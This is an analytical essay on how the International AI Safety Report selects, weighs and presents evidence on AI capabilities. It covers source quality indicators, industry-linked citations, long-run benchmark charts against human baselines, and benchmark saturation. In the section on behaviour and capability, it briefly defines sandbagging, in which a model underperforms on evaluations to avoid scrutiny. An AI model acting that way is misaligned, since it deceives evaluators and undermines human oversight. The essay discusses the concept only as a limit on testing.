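# How the International AI Safety Report Summarises Evidence on AI Capabilities

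## The report, its editions and the terms it uses

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review, written for policymakers, of research on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks and which most people know from chatbots such as ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. The report mostly gathers and weighs other researchers' findings on three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and how people can manage those risks. The answers to the last two depend heavily on the first, because *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) traces many of the risks in large part to the technology's abilities.

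### The mandate and the people

In November 2023, government representatives met leaders from universities, business and civil society at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI Safety Summit. The nations present, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN) agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), appeared six months later.

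The British government started the process and still provides much of the staff. The secretariat is based in the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, and shares the work with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A team of independent researchers, led by the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has full discretion over the content. Bengio has written that the UK's agreement to this was important to him. The writing team for the 2026 edition had more than 30 members, from universities, think tanks and research organisations such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI development. Senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, comment on drafts.

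Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the Interim Report, 30 countries, the EU and the UN each nominated a member; by the 2025 Report the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined them. Members include academics and officials. China's is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the United States sent an official from its Department of Commerce in 2024 and 2025. The panel advised on the scope of the Interim Report and then commented on the full draft. Bengio (2025) states in *Second Key Update* that the panel gave only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. Nominating a panel member therefore does not mean that a government has approved the findings, and the disclaimers at the front of the full editions make the same point.

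The United States is on the panel lists of 2024 and 2025 but not on the list in the second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The other 29 countries on the 2025 list all stayed. The 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which counts countries and organisations together. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a page by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) on the Chair's website, gives the breakdown as 29 nations plus the UN, the OECD and the EU.

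Drafts go through several rounds of comment. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of individual parts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so these companies could comment on the report's assessment of their own systems. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

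No edition of the report recommends policies. The report describes evidence and leaves the choice of response to governments, though it also lists problems that policymakers face. For example, the 2025 chapter on capabilities warns that multiple-choice tests may not measure what AI can do in the settings most relevant to risk.

### The editions

The Interim Report came out in May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit and had 75 expert contributors. The first full edition, the 2025 Report, had 96 contributors and appeared in January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. It was slightly out of date when published, because writing had ended in early December 2024 and OpenAI had since shared test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier model on several hard tests. Bengio added a Chair's note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities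 since the report was written.

In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves too quickly for one publication a year, and introduced the first of two short supplements, the Key Updates. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a page on each. According to its *First key update* (2025), the first was published on 15 October 2025 and covers capabilities and their implications for risk. According to its *Second key update* (2025), the second was published on 25 November 2025 and covers technical safeguards and risk management. When the department revised these pages on 1 June 2026, it still counted only two Key Updates.

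The 2026 Report followed on 3 February 2026, with more than 100 contributors. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report issued an accompanying press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The summit for this edition was the India AI Impact Summit.

| Edition | Published | Contributors | Summit | Where the capability evidence sits |
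|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | May 2024 | 75 | Seoul, May 2024 | Chapters 2 and 3 |
| 2025 Report | January 2025 | 96 | Paris, February 2025 | Chapter 1 |
| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | – | – | Most of the document |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | – | – | Little; its subject is safeguards |
| 2026 Report | 3 February 2026 | Over 100 | India, 2026 | Chapter 1 |

Chapter 2 of the Interim Report describes what general-purpose AI can do, how its abilities have grown and where they may go. Chapter 3 covers how researchers assess AI through case studies, benchmarks, deliberate attacks and audits, and why each method falls short. The full editions have one chapter on capabilities and no separate chapter on method. The 2025 Report splits its criticism of the tests between the capability chapter, which ends its account of current abilities with a list of evidence gaps,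 and the chapter on risk management. The 2026 Report gives this criticism more prominence under the name "evaluation gap", which means that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use.

Chapter 1 of each full edition has the same three parts: how developers build general-purpose AI, what it can do now, and what it may do in the coming years. Some evidence on capabilities, such as statements about hacking or biology, is in the chapters on risk. For instance, the 2026 edition's discussion of cyberattacks reports that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition.

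### What the report covers and leaves out

All editions focus on the most advanced general-purpose AI and its risks. The report calls the benefits vast but leaves them out of scope. It is therefore more likely to include evidence of an ability that could help an attacker than of one that could help a farmer.

In 2026 the scope narrowed further. After consultation, the team decided to focus on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics dropped. The team chose this focus partly because scientific evidence at the frontier is thin, which makes the "evidence dilemma" sharpest there. Policymakers must choose between acting early on weak evidence and waiting too long for strong evidence. The team also wanted to complement other bodies, especially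 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has a wider scope. That panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Bengio helps lead both efforts, and their subjects overlap.

The narrower scope removes little of the material on capabilities, because Chapter 1 keeps its three-part structure. It does make the chapter more important, because the frontier of capability now determines which risks the report covers. Misjudging where that frontier lies would also mean misjudging which risks belong in the report.

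### The basic terms

*General-purpose AI* covers models and systems that can perform, or that people can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Adapting here means training a model further on a smaller dataset, wording its instructions carefully, or building it into a larger product. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The definition depends on the variety of tasks, not of data. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, counts as general-purpose because researchers can use it for many tasks within biology. The Interim Report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would equal or surpass people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

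A *model* is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window, a content filter or web access, to make something people can use. In the 2025 Report's example, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. The difference affects how to read a test score, because the same model can perform differently in different systems.

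*Capabilities* are the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them. The 2026 glossary adds "in specific conditions" to the definition used in 2025.

A *benchmark* is a standardised test, usually with a numerical score, that lets researchers compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The 2025 glossary describes those tasks as designed to represent real-world usage. The 2026 wording is "often designed" to do so, a slightly weaker claim that fits the new emphasis on the evaluation gap. *Evaluation* is a broader term for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. Benchmarks are one method of evaluation. Another is red-teaming, in which testers search for ways to make a system fail or misbehave.

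An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings. It might create files, browse the web or hand part of a job to another agent. *Scaffolding* is the extra software that makes this possible. It can be as simple as access to a calculator, or it can break a large task into a plan, store notes and run the code the model writes. The distinction between model and system matters especially for agents, because an agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffolding.

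### Behaviour and capability

The Interim Report notes that the field has no widely accepted definition of "capability", partly because nobody can observe a capability directly. Researchers can observe only a system's behaviour, which consists of its outputs or actions and the context in which it produces them, including the prompt. They collect and summarise behaviour across many contexts to form an impression of what the system is capable of, so any statement that AI can do something is an inference from such a summary.

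A tester who asks a model to add two long numbers and gets wrong answers may conclude that the model cannot add them. That inference can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite a sharp jump in performance at adding large numbers once researchers prompted models to work step by step. The model itself need not change for this to happen, so the tester would have recorded its behaviour correctly but underestimated its capability.

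Tests can underestimate a model's abilities in several other ways. A model tested without a web browser can't look up facts it lacks. Models often give better answers when they can use more computing power on each question, for example to write out longer intermediate reasoning. Developers and users also keep finding improvements after release. The 2025 Report cites a review of 16 such techniques, which typically used less than 1% of the computation that went into a model's initial training. The gains were roughly what developers would expect from using five times as much computation in that training. A test on release day therefore measures what people know how to get out of a model at that point. The 2026 Report adds the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability on an evaluation, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions.

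Tests can also overstate a system's abilities. A system may answer the test questions well but do worse when the wording, language or setting changes. Results depend heavily on which examples the testers chose and how they phrased the instructions. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memory.

These errors weaken negative claims more than positive ones. If a system completes a task in a fair test, it can do the task under at least those conditions, though how often and how widely remains open. If it fails, the tester learns only that this attempt to draw out the ability did not work. For this reason, the 2025 Report stresses how hard it is to establish that a system lacks a capability, including a dangerous one. The same caution should apply to the milder "cannot" statements in each edition, such as those about household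 robots or long projects, because they rest on failures under the methods of the time.

Positive claims can also mislead when their conditions are left out. The 2026 Report states in its opening pages that AI agents can "reliably complete" some coding tasks that take a person about thirty minutes. Chapter 1 later gives the figure behind this claim, a success rate of about 80% on well-specified software tasks. An engineer who failed one such task in five would not usually be called reliable, and Bengio and colleagues note that 80% is probably too low for many professional settings.

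## How sources are chosen and weighed

The 80% success rate on coding tasks was measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and almost every other number in the report also comes from outside sources. The report's writers run no tests of their own and do not pool the results of several studies into one estimate. They read papers, company documents and evaluators' results, decide which are relevant to a question, and write a narrative with numbered citations. For the 2026 Report, the team also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on new forecasts and with the OECD on scenarios for 2030, but its account of what AI can do today still consists of other people's findings. The reliability of that account depends on which sources the writers chose and how much weight they gave each one.

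### Six indicators of quality

Much AI research reaches the public without peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. In the 2025 Report, Bengio accepts such work because the field develops rapidly, but commits to citing "only high-quality sources". He lists six indicators of quality:

- The work is an original contribution that advances the field.
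- Its authors engage comprehensively with earlier research, credit it and interpret it accurately.
- They discuss possible objections in good faith.
- They describe their methods clearly and discuss the choice of methods critically.
- They clearly point out the limitations of their methods.
- The work has influenced the scientific community.

In the Interim Report, Bengio called the items on the same list "criteria". The looser word "indicators" is more accurate, because he never says how many a source must meet. The introduction to the 2026 Report has no such list. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that some risks have robust empirical support, while the case for others depends on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

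System cards, which AI companies publish with their models to describe their tests and safety measures, are a useful test of the six indicators. The 2025 report cites the system card for OpenAI's o1 model for two coding results: a rank at the 89th percentile of human competitors on the programming site Codeforces, and a 41% success rate on a sample of real engineering tasks.

Such a card easily meets the indicators for originality and influence. The scores are new, because the company can test a model before anyone outside has access to it, and researchers pay attention to them. But that attention is mostly due to the model and is weak evidence of the document's quality. Cards only partly meet the indicators for methods and limitations. They often describe the tests, but a benchmark score means much less if the questions were in the model's training data, and Bengio and colleagues report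 that most developers neither track nor disclose this. The indicators about earlier research and possible objections suit a scholarly paper better than a product document, in which a company has little reason to argue against its own score.

The card therefore qualifies only on a lenient reading of the list. The writers accept it, and they seem to have had little alternative, since a review without company documents would have contained little about the newest models.

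### What the asterisks show

In the full editions, an asterisk on a citation number marks a link to the AI industry. In the 2025 key, it means that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that at least half of a preprint's authors work for such a company (a preprint is a paper released before peer review). The 2026 key raises the threshold to more than half. Counting the asterisks gives a rough measure of how much of the capability evidence comes from firms with a commercial interest in it.

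| Passage | Works cited | With an asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: chart of AI and human scores on benchmarks | 8 | 4 |
| 2025: kinds of input and output that AI can handle | 37 | 24 |
| 2025: factual and common-sense errors of language models | 14 | 3 |
| 2025: whole section on current capabilities | 104 | 50 |
| 2026: whole section on current capabilities | 88 | 32 |

The International AI Safety Report cites mostly company sources when it describes what AI systems can do, and few when it describes what they get wrong. This is roughly to be expected, since companies publish scores and academics look for failures. It does not mean that the scores are wrong. Company researchers also publish unfavourable results. For example, the 2025 report uses an asterisk to mark as company research a study that found models do worse on simple maths problems when someone inserts an irrelevant sentence.

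The share of sources marked with an asterisk fell from 48% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. A new passage on how AI performs across languages and cultures, which cites mostly academic work, accounts for part of the drop. Without that passage the share would still have fallen to 39%, so most of the drop comes from elsewhere in the section. The writers seem to have found more outside evidence.

The counts are only approximate. The 2025 key assigns asterisks to company publications and preprints, so a paper by company researchers has none if a journal or conference has published it. The paper that introduced GPT-3, by a team mostly at OpenAI, has no asterisk for this reason. Google's paper applying the transformer (the design behind most language models) to images has no asterisk in 2025, when the writers cite the conference version, but has one in 2026, when they cite the preprint. The marking is also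 inconsistent. Of two preprints in the 2025 list by the same five authors, led by the cognitive scientist Tom McCoy, only one has an asterisk. Bengio warns in the key that the classification is for information only and is not exhaustive. The 2025 figure is precise enough to support "about half", but nothing more exact.

An asterisk also doesn't show how much weight the writers gave a source. Sometimes the prose makes the origin clear. The 2025 text, for example, describes Anthropic "reporting" that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet system answered over 90% of questions correctly on three image-based benchmarks. Elsewhere, the text says o1 "performs" at the 89th percentile on Codeforces, and only the asterisk shows that the claim is OpenAI's. Policymakers short of time who read only the executive summaries and "key information" boxes won't see even the asterisk, because those parts have no citation numbers.

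### Who checks the draft

Companies supply much of the evidence, but Bengio wrote in the Interim Report, the first edition, that he had intentionally excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. He also invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition, because companies had driven most of the recent progress and the report already cited their research. The 2025 Report lists 14 industry reviewers and the 2026 Report lists 18. OpenAI appears only on the 2026 list, although its models are among the main subjects of both reports.

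Companies invited to comment can catch mistakes because their staff know things about the models that nobody else does. They can also press for a more favourable description of their own products. As a safeguard, the writers decide which comments to adopt, but readers cannot judge how well this works without seeing the comments and replies, and the contents pages of the two full editions list no section for either.

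The Interim Report includes "differing views" from the Expert Advisory Panel just before the glossary, all of them from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, which would weaken the report's influence. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and on human rights assessments. Later editions partly address his complaint about tone. The 2025 Report states near the front that AI helps people and organisations be more effective in most applications, and the 2026 summary mentions uses in healthcare, research and education, but both editions remain focused on risk.

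Bengio said the next edition should cover more research, synthesise it better, and sometimes state how convincing individual studies are, judging by their methods. The last change matters most to readers of the capability chapters, but he has made it only in places, and most citations come without any such assessment. One exception is in the First Key Update, which reports that AI agents may be improving at computer use and self-driving about as fast as at software tasks, but adds that the evidence for those two areas is less robust.

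*Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) calls for governments, researchers and civil society from the Global South to have a larger role in the full report. Okolo had contributed to the Interim Report on the poor representation of non-Western languages and cultures in AI systems. This matters for the capability evidence because tests run mainly in English show what AI can do for English speakers.

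The 2026 Report partly meets Okolo's request. Its reviewers include the African Centre for Technology Studies and two African companies, Digital Umuganda and Qhala. Its capability chapter now reports a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. But it has no separate sections on bias or the global AI divide, two subjects she had pressed, because the team had narrowed the report's scope.

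### Comparison with a systematic review

Medical researchers have a stricter way of summarising evidence, called a systematic review. The reviewers fix a question in advance, publish the search terms and databases they used, and set rules for which studies to include. They report how many studies they rejected and why. They then grade the certainty of the evidence, often from high to very low, and pool the results into one estimate if the studies are similar enough.

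Unlike a systematic review, the AI Safety Report gives no search terms or count of rejected studies in the introductions to its three main editions, and its six indicators leave much more to judgement than inclusion rules do. The difference is clearest where studies disagree. On AI coding assistants, the 2025 edition gives productivity gains of "8–22% to 56%", with one citation for each end of the range. Only the 56% figure has an asterisk, but the sentence treats both alike. If this were a systematic review, its writers would have had to say how many other studies existed, whether the tasks were comparable and which result deserved more trust.

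Looser rules have advantages here. The evidence on capabilities includes exam scores, competition results, surveys, laboratory demonstrations and field experiments, which can't be pooled in a common unit. A narrative review can put these side by side and explain how they relate. It can also include a single odd experiment that exposes a weakness in a popular test, even if a pooled average would hide it. A narrative review is also faster. Bengio's team produced the Interim Report in six months, while a full systematic review can take longer than a leading AI model stays in use.

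The drawback is that nobody can repeat the selection. A second team could apply the same six indicators, choose different papers and reach a different emphasis, and nobody could tell which team had followed the method better. Omissions are especially hard to detect, and readers who notice one cannot know whether the writers judged the study weak, ran out of space or never found it. The report's main protection against this is the number and variety of people who read the drafts, any of whom can point out a missing paper. This helps, but it depends on who the reviewers are and leaves no record that an outsider could check.

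### Cutoff dates and the Key Updates

Like a systematic review, each full edition has a closing date for evidence. For the 2025 Report it was 5 December 2024, and the 2026 Report covers work published before December 2025. The writers have to stop adding evidence at some point so that reviewers have a stable draft to comment on, and readers can see from the stated date what the assessment could not include.

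OpenAI's o3 results came out weeks after the first closing date. Bengio discussed them only in the Chair's note at the front, and footnotes on the summary boxes of the capability sections refer readers to it. This left the reviewed text unchanged, but some of the boxes were out of date on the day of publication.

Bengio introduced the Key Updates because AI can change significantly within months or even weeks, as he wrote in the foreword to the first. He and his lead writers gave a second reason in the essay that accompanied that update. They wrote that people quickly get used to new abilities, so capabilities that would have startled them a year earlier get only a brief mention in product updates. This makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving. Regular written assessments give people a fixed point for comparison.

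Faster publication seems to have reduced outside review. The panel still gave technical feedback on the First Key Update, but the acknowledgements thank only five outside commentators by name, and no companies or civil society organisations. The updates have also not appeared regularly, with only two published by June 2026. As of December 2026, the newest evidence in the 2026 Report is a year old. The First Key Update came out just over ten months after the 2025 Report's closing date, so by the Chair's reasoning another update is due.

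### The gaps that the writers list

Each capability section of the full editions lists what the evidence does not cover. Bengio names three gaps in the 2025 Report's section on current capabilities. The 2026 Report returns to all three but repeats only one in nearly the same form.

There is no comprehensive, up-to-date index of AI capabilities. In 2025, Bengio described the available evidence as an ad hoc patchwork of academic and industry publications. A year later, Bengio and colleagues made the same complaint, including about their own work, and called existing reviews "static snapshots" of a fast-moving field. They added that researchers have no widely accepted way of classifying capabilities. A complete index would need one, so this gap has arguably grown.

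Another gap on the 2025 list is that evaluation results often fail to replicate, meaning that repeating a test, or running it on different data, gives a different result. Bengio proposed large, varied datasets that testers expand over time. The 2026 section instead focuses on two likely causes of misleading scores: models may have seen the test questions during training, and automated tests in a controlled setting tend to overestimate how useful a system will be in practice. This gives policymakers something more specific to ask a developer about, but it leaves out the simple question of whether anyone has got the same result twice, which they could ask about any score.

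The last of the three is about how much AI helps the people who use it, known as "uplift". In 2025 there was no standard way of measuring this. Researchers tested it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but often kept the details confidential. The 2026 glossary defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who have access to an AI system and people who have a relevant alternative, such as the internet without AI. By then the results were a problem as well as the standards. Many studies find a benefit, but one finds that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and Bengio and colleagues call the overall evidence inconclusive. They also cite research showing that a model's accuracy when tested alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model will do together. This weakens any argument that infers a practical effect directly from a benchmark score.

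Computer Weekly's coverage of the 2026 edition quoted the writers' admission that gaps in the evidence "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". One of these gaps would remain however the sources were chosen. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use internally but have not released, and a review of published research can describe those systems only as far as the companies choose to write about them.

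## Long-run benchmark charts and comparisons with human scores

The first two editions open their case for rapid progress with a chart comparing AI scores on about ten benchmarks, from 1998 to 2024, with human performance. By the end of that period, AI had passed the human level on many of them. The chart appeared in the Interim Report, and the 2025 Report updated it. Both reports conclude from it that progress has been rapid and has often exceeded AI experts' expectations on widely used metrics.

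### The tests in the chart

Six of the curves come from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a website where people write test questions to fool AI models. Bengio took the scores for three newer tests from the papers that introduced those tests and from AI developers' publications. Neither edition's caption names a source for the MATH scores.

| Benchmark | Task | Source of the scores |
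|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reading handwritten digits | Kiela and colleagues |
| Switchboard | Transcribing telephone conversations | Same |
| ImageNet | Naming what is in a photograph | Same |
| SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 | Answering questions about a Wikipedia passage | Same |
| GLUE | Several tests of understanding English text | Same |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Test makers and AI developers |
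| BIG-Bench | A large, mixed set of tasks for language models | Test makers and AI developers |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Test makers and AI developers |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Not given |

Many of the early systems were narrow AI, such as programs that could only read handwritten digits. The 2025 caption mentions this twice, while the Interim caption omits it. Each curve combines results from different systems, so the chart tracks a whole field of research over 26 years. Its evidence on general-purpose AI comes from the last few years, when, according to Bengio, language models went from well below the average human test subject to near human level on many broad tests.

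Kiela and colleagues drew their original chart for a different purpose, which was to argue that tests stop being useful too quickly. They captioned it as a picture of "benchmark saturation". The makers of GLUE, a language benchmark, had thought that the methods of the day could not solve it, yet it saturated within a year. Kiela and colleagues also warned readers not to infer that AI had human-like language abilities. The best systems scored above 90% on two standard tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another. When people wrote new questions of the same kind to fool such systems, the best scores on later rounds of these questions were at or below 50%.

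Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, so the 50% figure doesn't show what models get wrong now. The warning about the human line still applies, because a system can cross it on one set of questions and do worse than people on another set of the same type. Bengio gives a similar caution in both editions but softened it slightly, calling benchmarks "highly limited" compared to real-world tasks in the Interim Report and "limited" in the 2025 Report.

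### How the scale works

The tests use different units, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly or the share of words transcribed wrongly, so their raw scores can't share an axis. Kiela and colleagues put them on a common scale by setting the first recorded AI score on each test to −1 and the human score to 0. Neither of Bengio's captions explains this scale, although six of the curves come from Kiela and colleagues' chart.

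The conversion has two steps. Subtracting the human score from the AI score puts human performance at 0. Dividing the result by the distance between the human score and the first AI score then puts the first AI score at −1:

value = (AI score − human score) ÷ (human score − first AI score)

A value of −0.5 means AI has closed half of the original gap, and +0.5 means it has passed the human score by half the size of that gap.

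This makes it easy to see when AI overtook people on each test, but it hides how much AI had to improve to do so. Suppose the first system scores 80% on one test where people score 85%, and 5% on another where people score 90%. Both curves start at −1 and reach human level at 0. A gain of five percentage points closes the whole gap on the first test but only a seventeenth of the gap on the second. Readers therefore can't compare the steepness of two curves directly, which is a problem because the chart is mainly about the speed of progress. The position of the human line also depends on which people the researchers tested.

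### MATH and its six human testers

Bengio singles out MATH as an example in both editions. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 high-school competition problems and graded them from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A computer checks each final answer against the correct one. The language models they tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, which Bengio summarises as about 5%.

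Progress on MATH was faster than expected. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, on existing trends, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to score 40%. The largest model they tested had about 10¹¹. They called a 10³⁵-parameter model impractical and said large gains would need new algorithms. Two years later GPT-4 scored 42.5%, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8%.

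The forecast was wrong about the timing, but Hendrycks and colleagues were partly right about the remedy. In their 2021 experiments, models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering. Writing out the reasoning later became one of the main reasons for the rise, because o1 gained much of its strength from training to write long chains of thought.

Before o1, other researchers had raised GPT-4's score to 84.3% by changing how they used the model. Nearly half of the rise from 5% to 94.8% therefore came from using the same model differently.

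The human side of the comparison is much thinner. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 20 problems at random and gave them to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand. They called the result "rough but informative". The students scored as follows:

- 8 out of 20 (40%): a doctoral student in computer science who does not especially like mathematics
- 13 out of 20 (65%): a student ambivalent about mathematics
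- 14 and 15 out of 20 (70% and 75%): two students who like mathematics
- 18 out of 20 (90%): a student who had a perfect score on a national competition paper and had attended the US olympiad several times
- 18 out of 20 (90%): a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO)

Any of these could serve as the human score in the formula. So could 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues say an expert could in theory reach with enough time. With 5% as the first AI score, the same AI results then land in very different places:

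| AI result on MATH | Human score 40% (doctoral student) | Human score 72.5% (median of the six) | Human score 90% (IMO medallist) | Human score 100% (expert with unlimited time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, first models, 2021 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 42.5%, GPT-4 | +0.07 | −0.44 | −0.56 | −0.61 |
| 84.3%, GPT-4 with better methods | +1.27 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| 94.8%, o1 | +1.57 | +0.33 | +0.06 | −0.05 |

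Against the medallist, o1 is just above human level, at about +0.06. Against the doctoral student it is far above it, at about +1.6, and against a flawless expert it is still below. The choice of human comparison also changes the date at which AI passes human level. GPT-4 passed the doctoral student in 2023, but no AI score in the table passed the medallist until o1 in 2024. Changing the first AI score from 5% to 3.0% or 6.9% has much less effect, moving o1's value against the medallist by less than 0.01.

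In the 2025 text, Bengio compares o1 with the medallist, the most demanding of the measured baselines. He writes that o1 matched "expert human testers", although his example is one person answering 20 questions. With so few questions, a score of 90% is compatible with a true success rate of about 70% to 97%. "Matched" is therefore fair, since the sample is too small to show that o1 beat the testers.

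The test conditions also held the medallist back. With three minutes per problem and no calculator, the test measured speed and care as well as mathematical ability, and both of the medallist's errors were small arithmetic slips. Bengio's remark that the hardest MATH problems "challenge international mathematics competition winners" therefore overstates the test's difficulty. By the end of 2024, o1 had shown that it could answer high-school competition questions about as accurately as a very strong student under time pressure.

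### The people behind the human line

Other tests in the chart have even weaker baselines. In the Interim Report's methods chapter, Bengio notes that the human score on ImageNet comes from a single graduate student who labelled images. The line at zero combines that student's labels with the scores of quite different people on other tests, though it looks like one standard. Bengio's wording also varies, from "average" human performance in the Interim text to human subjects "who are often experts" in the 2025 caption. Outperforming the average person is very different from outperforming a specialist, and readers can't tell from the line which an AI system has done.

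Bengio gives two further reasons for caution. People who label test data often disagree because of their culture, values or expertise, so a "wrong" answer may only be a minority view. Scores also leave out parts of human competence, such as coping when the task changes slightly. He considers comparisons more trustworthy when researchers recruit a varied group of people, accept more than one correct label where people reasonably differ, and account for the conditions people worked under.

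Some newer benchmarks come closer to this. For *Soohak* (2026), a set of difficult mathematics problems, the researchers recruited five teams of five people because they judged that one type of expert could not represent human performance on a test running from olympiad questions to research problems. The teams ranged from computer science students with olympiad experience to researchers with doctorates. On the 79 problems the teams attempted, a team of mathematics students with olympiad experience did best, beating both the researchers with doctorates and a team that included IMO gold medallists. Only one AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved more problems than all five teams combined.

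A chart with a single human line would have to use just one of these results. A range from the weakest team's score to the score of all the teams together would be less misleading. It would also show that "expert" is not a fixed level of performance, since more advanced qualifications did not lead to higher scores.

### Validity and faulty questions

The Interim Report divides the weaknesses of benchmarks into problems with internal or external validity. *Internal validity* is whether a score is a sound measurement in its own right. A test lacks it if it has too few questions to support a statistical claim or if some of its official answers are wrong. *External validity* is whether the score carries over to real settings. A model may do well on multiple-choice law questions and still be a poor legal adviser, because clients do not provide a list of possible answers.

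The 2025 Report uses different terms. Bengio asks whether a test is *valid* (measures what it should), *reliable* (gives consistent results) and *practical* (affordable and quick enough to run). Wrong answers now count against validity, and scores that change with the wording of a prompt count against reliability. The concerns are the same, but the 2025 terms are closer to those psychologists use for human tests.

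Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter most when scores are high. If the key is wrong on 5 questions in 100, a system that makes no mistakes will score 95%, and one that scores 97% has probably learned some of the errors. Once models score above 90%, part of the remaining gap may come from flaws in the test, and a two-point difference between models may not reflect any difference in ability.

It is harder to establish how common such errors are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of data on AI, reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems. These figures are probably misleading, because the chart behind them has an axis labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turn out to be faulty. If so, the 42% applies only to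 those 50 questions and not to the whole test. *RIMO* (2025), a paper introducing an olympiad benchmark, also reports that leading models exceed 95% on GSM8K, which would be hard to do if four questions in ten were faulty. The figures support the claim that popular tests contain errors, but they do not show that nearly half the questions in any test are invalid.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Systems can pass the human score before this happens. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of thousands of results in computer vision and language processing, gives ImageNet as an example of continuous growth, and ImageNet scores kept rising after they passed the human score. The study also found tests on which progress stalled and later resumed quickly.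 A flat stretch in a curve can therefore mean either that the test is saturated or that researchers have not yet found the next method.

MATH is now saturated. *RIMO* reports that recent commercial systems solve more than 90% of MATH problems, which limits the benchmark's use for telling them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation with an index that compares the spread of scores among the top models with the statistical uncertainty. The index is 0.92 for a 500-problem version of MATH, which is classed as very high saturation, and the differences between the top models are not statistically meaningful. The index is only 0.22 for Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test of expert knowledge, because the top models were still 11.4 points apart.

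The same study found that LiveBench, a benchmark of mixed tasks, had an index of 0.99 although the best models scored only about 79%. The models had bunched together well below full marks, so the benchmark could no longer rank them even though they had not solved it. Looking only for scores near 100% will miss this kind of saturation.

Low saturation may not last long either. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam within a year, and that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. The curves on a long-run chart stop being informative soon after they reach the line, so the chart can show continued progress only if someone keeps adding new tests. Researchers pay most attention to tests on which systems are improving, so a chart of popular tests will probably contain few where progress has stalled. This makes the chart a poor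 sample of everything AI might be asked to do, though it doesn't make the individual scores wrong.

### Prices at a fixed MMLU score

The 2025 Report also uses MMLU when comparing the cost of models. It groups models with about the same MMLU score and plots how many words each one generates per dollar, because prices alone are not very useful for comparing two models if one is much better than the other.

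| MMLU score | Earlier model | Later or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| About 44% | GPT-3 175B (a version from after September 2022) | Llama 2 7B |
| About 82% | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini |
| About 86% | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1-mini |

Bengio's headline claim is that prices at a given level of capability have fallen by "multiple orders of magnitude", or factors of ten. The example in his text, for the lowest level, supports a fall of a little more than one order of magnitude. Generating a million words cost about $25 with GPT-3 in 2022 and almost $1 with Llama 2 7B in 2023, a 25-fold fall in about a year.

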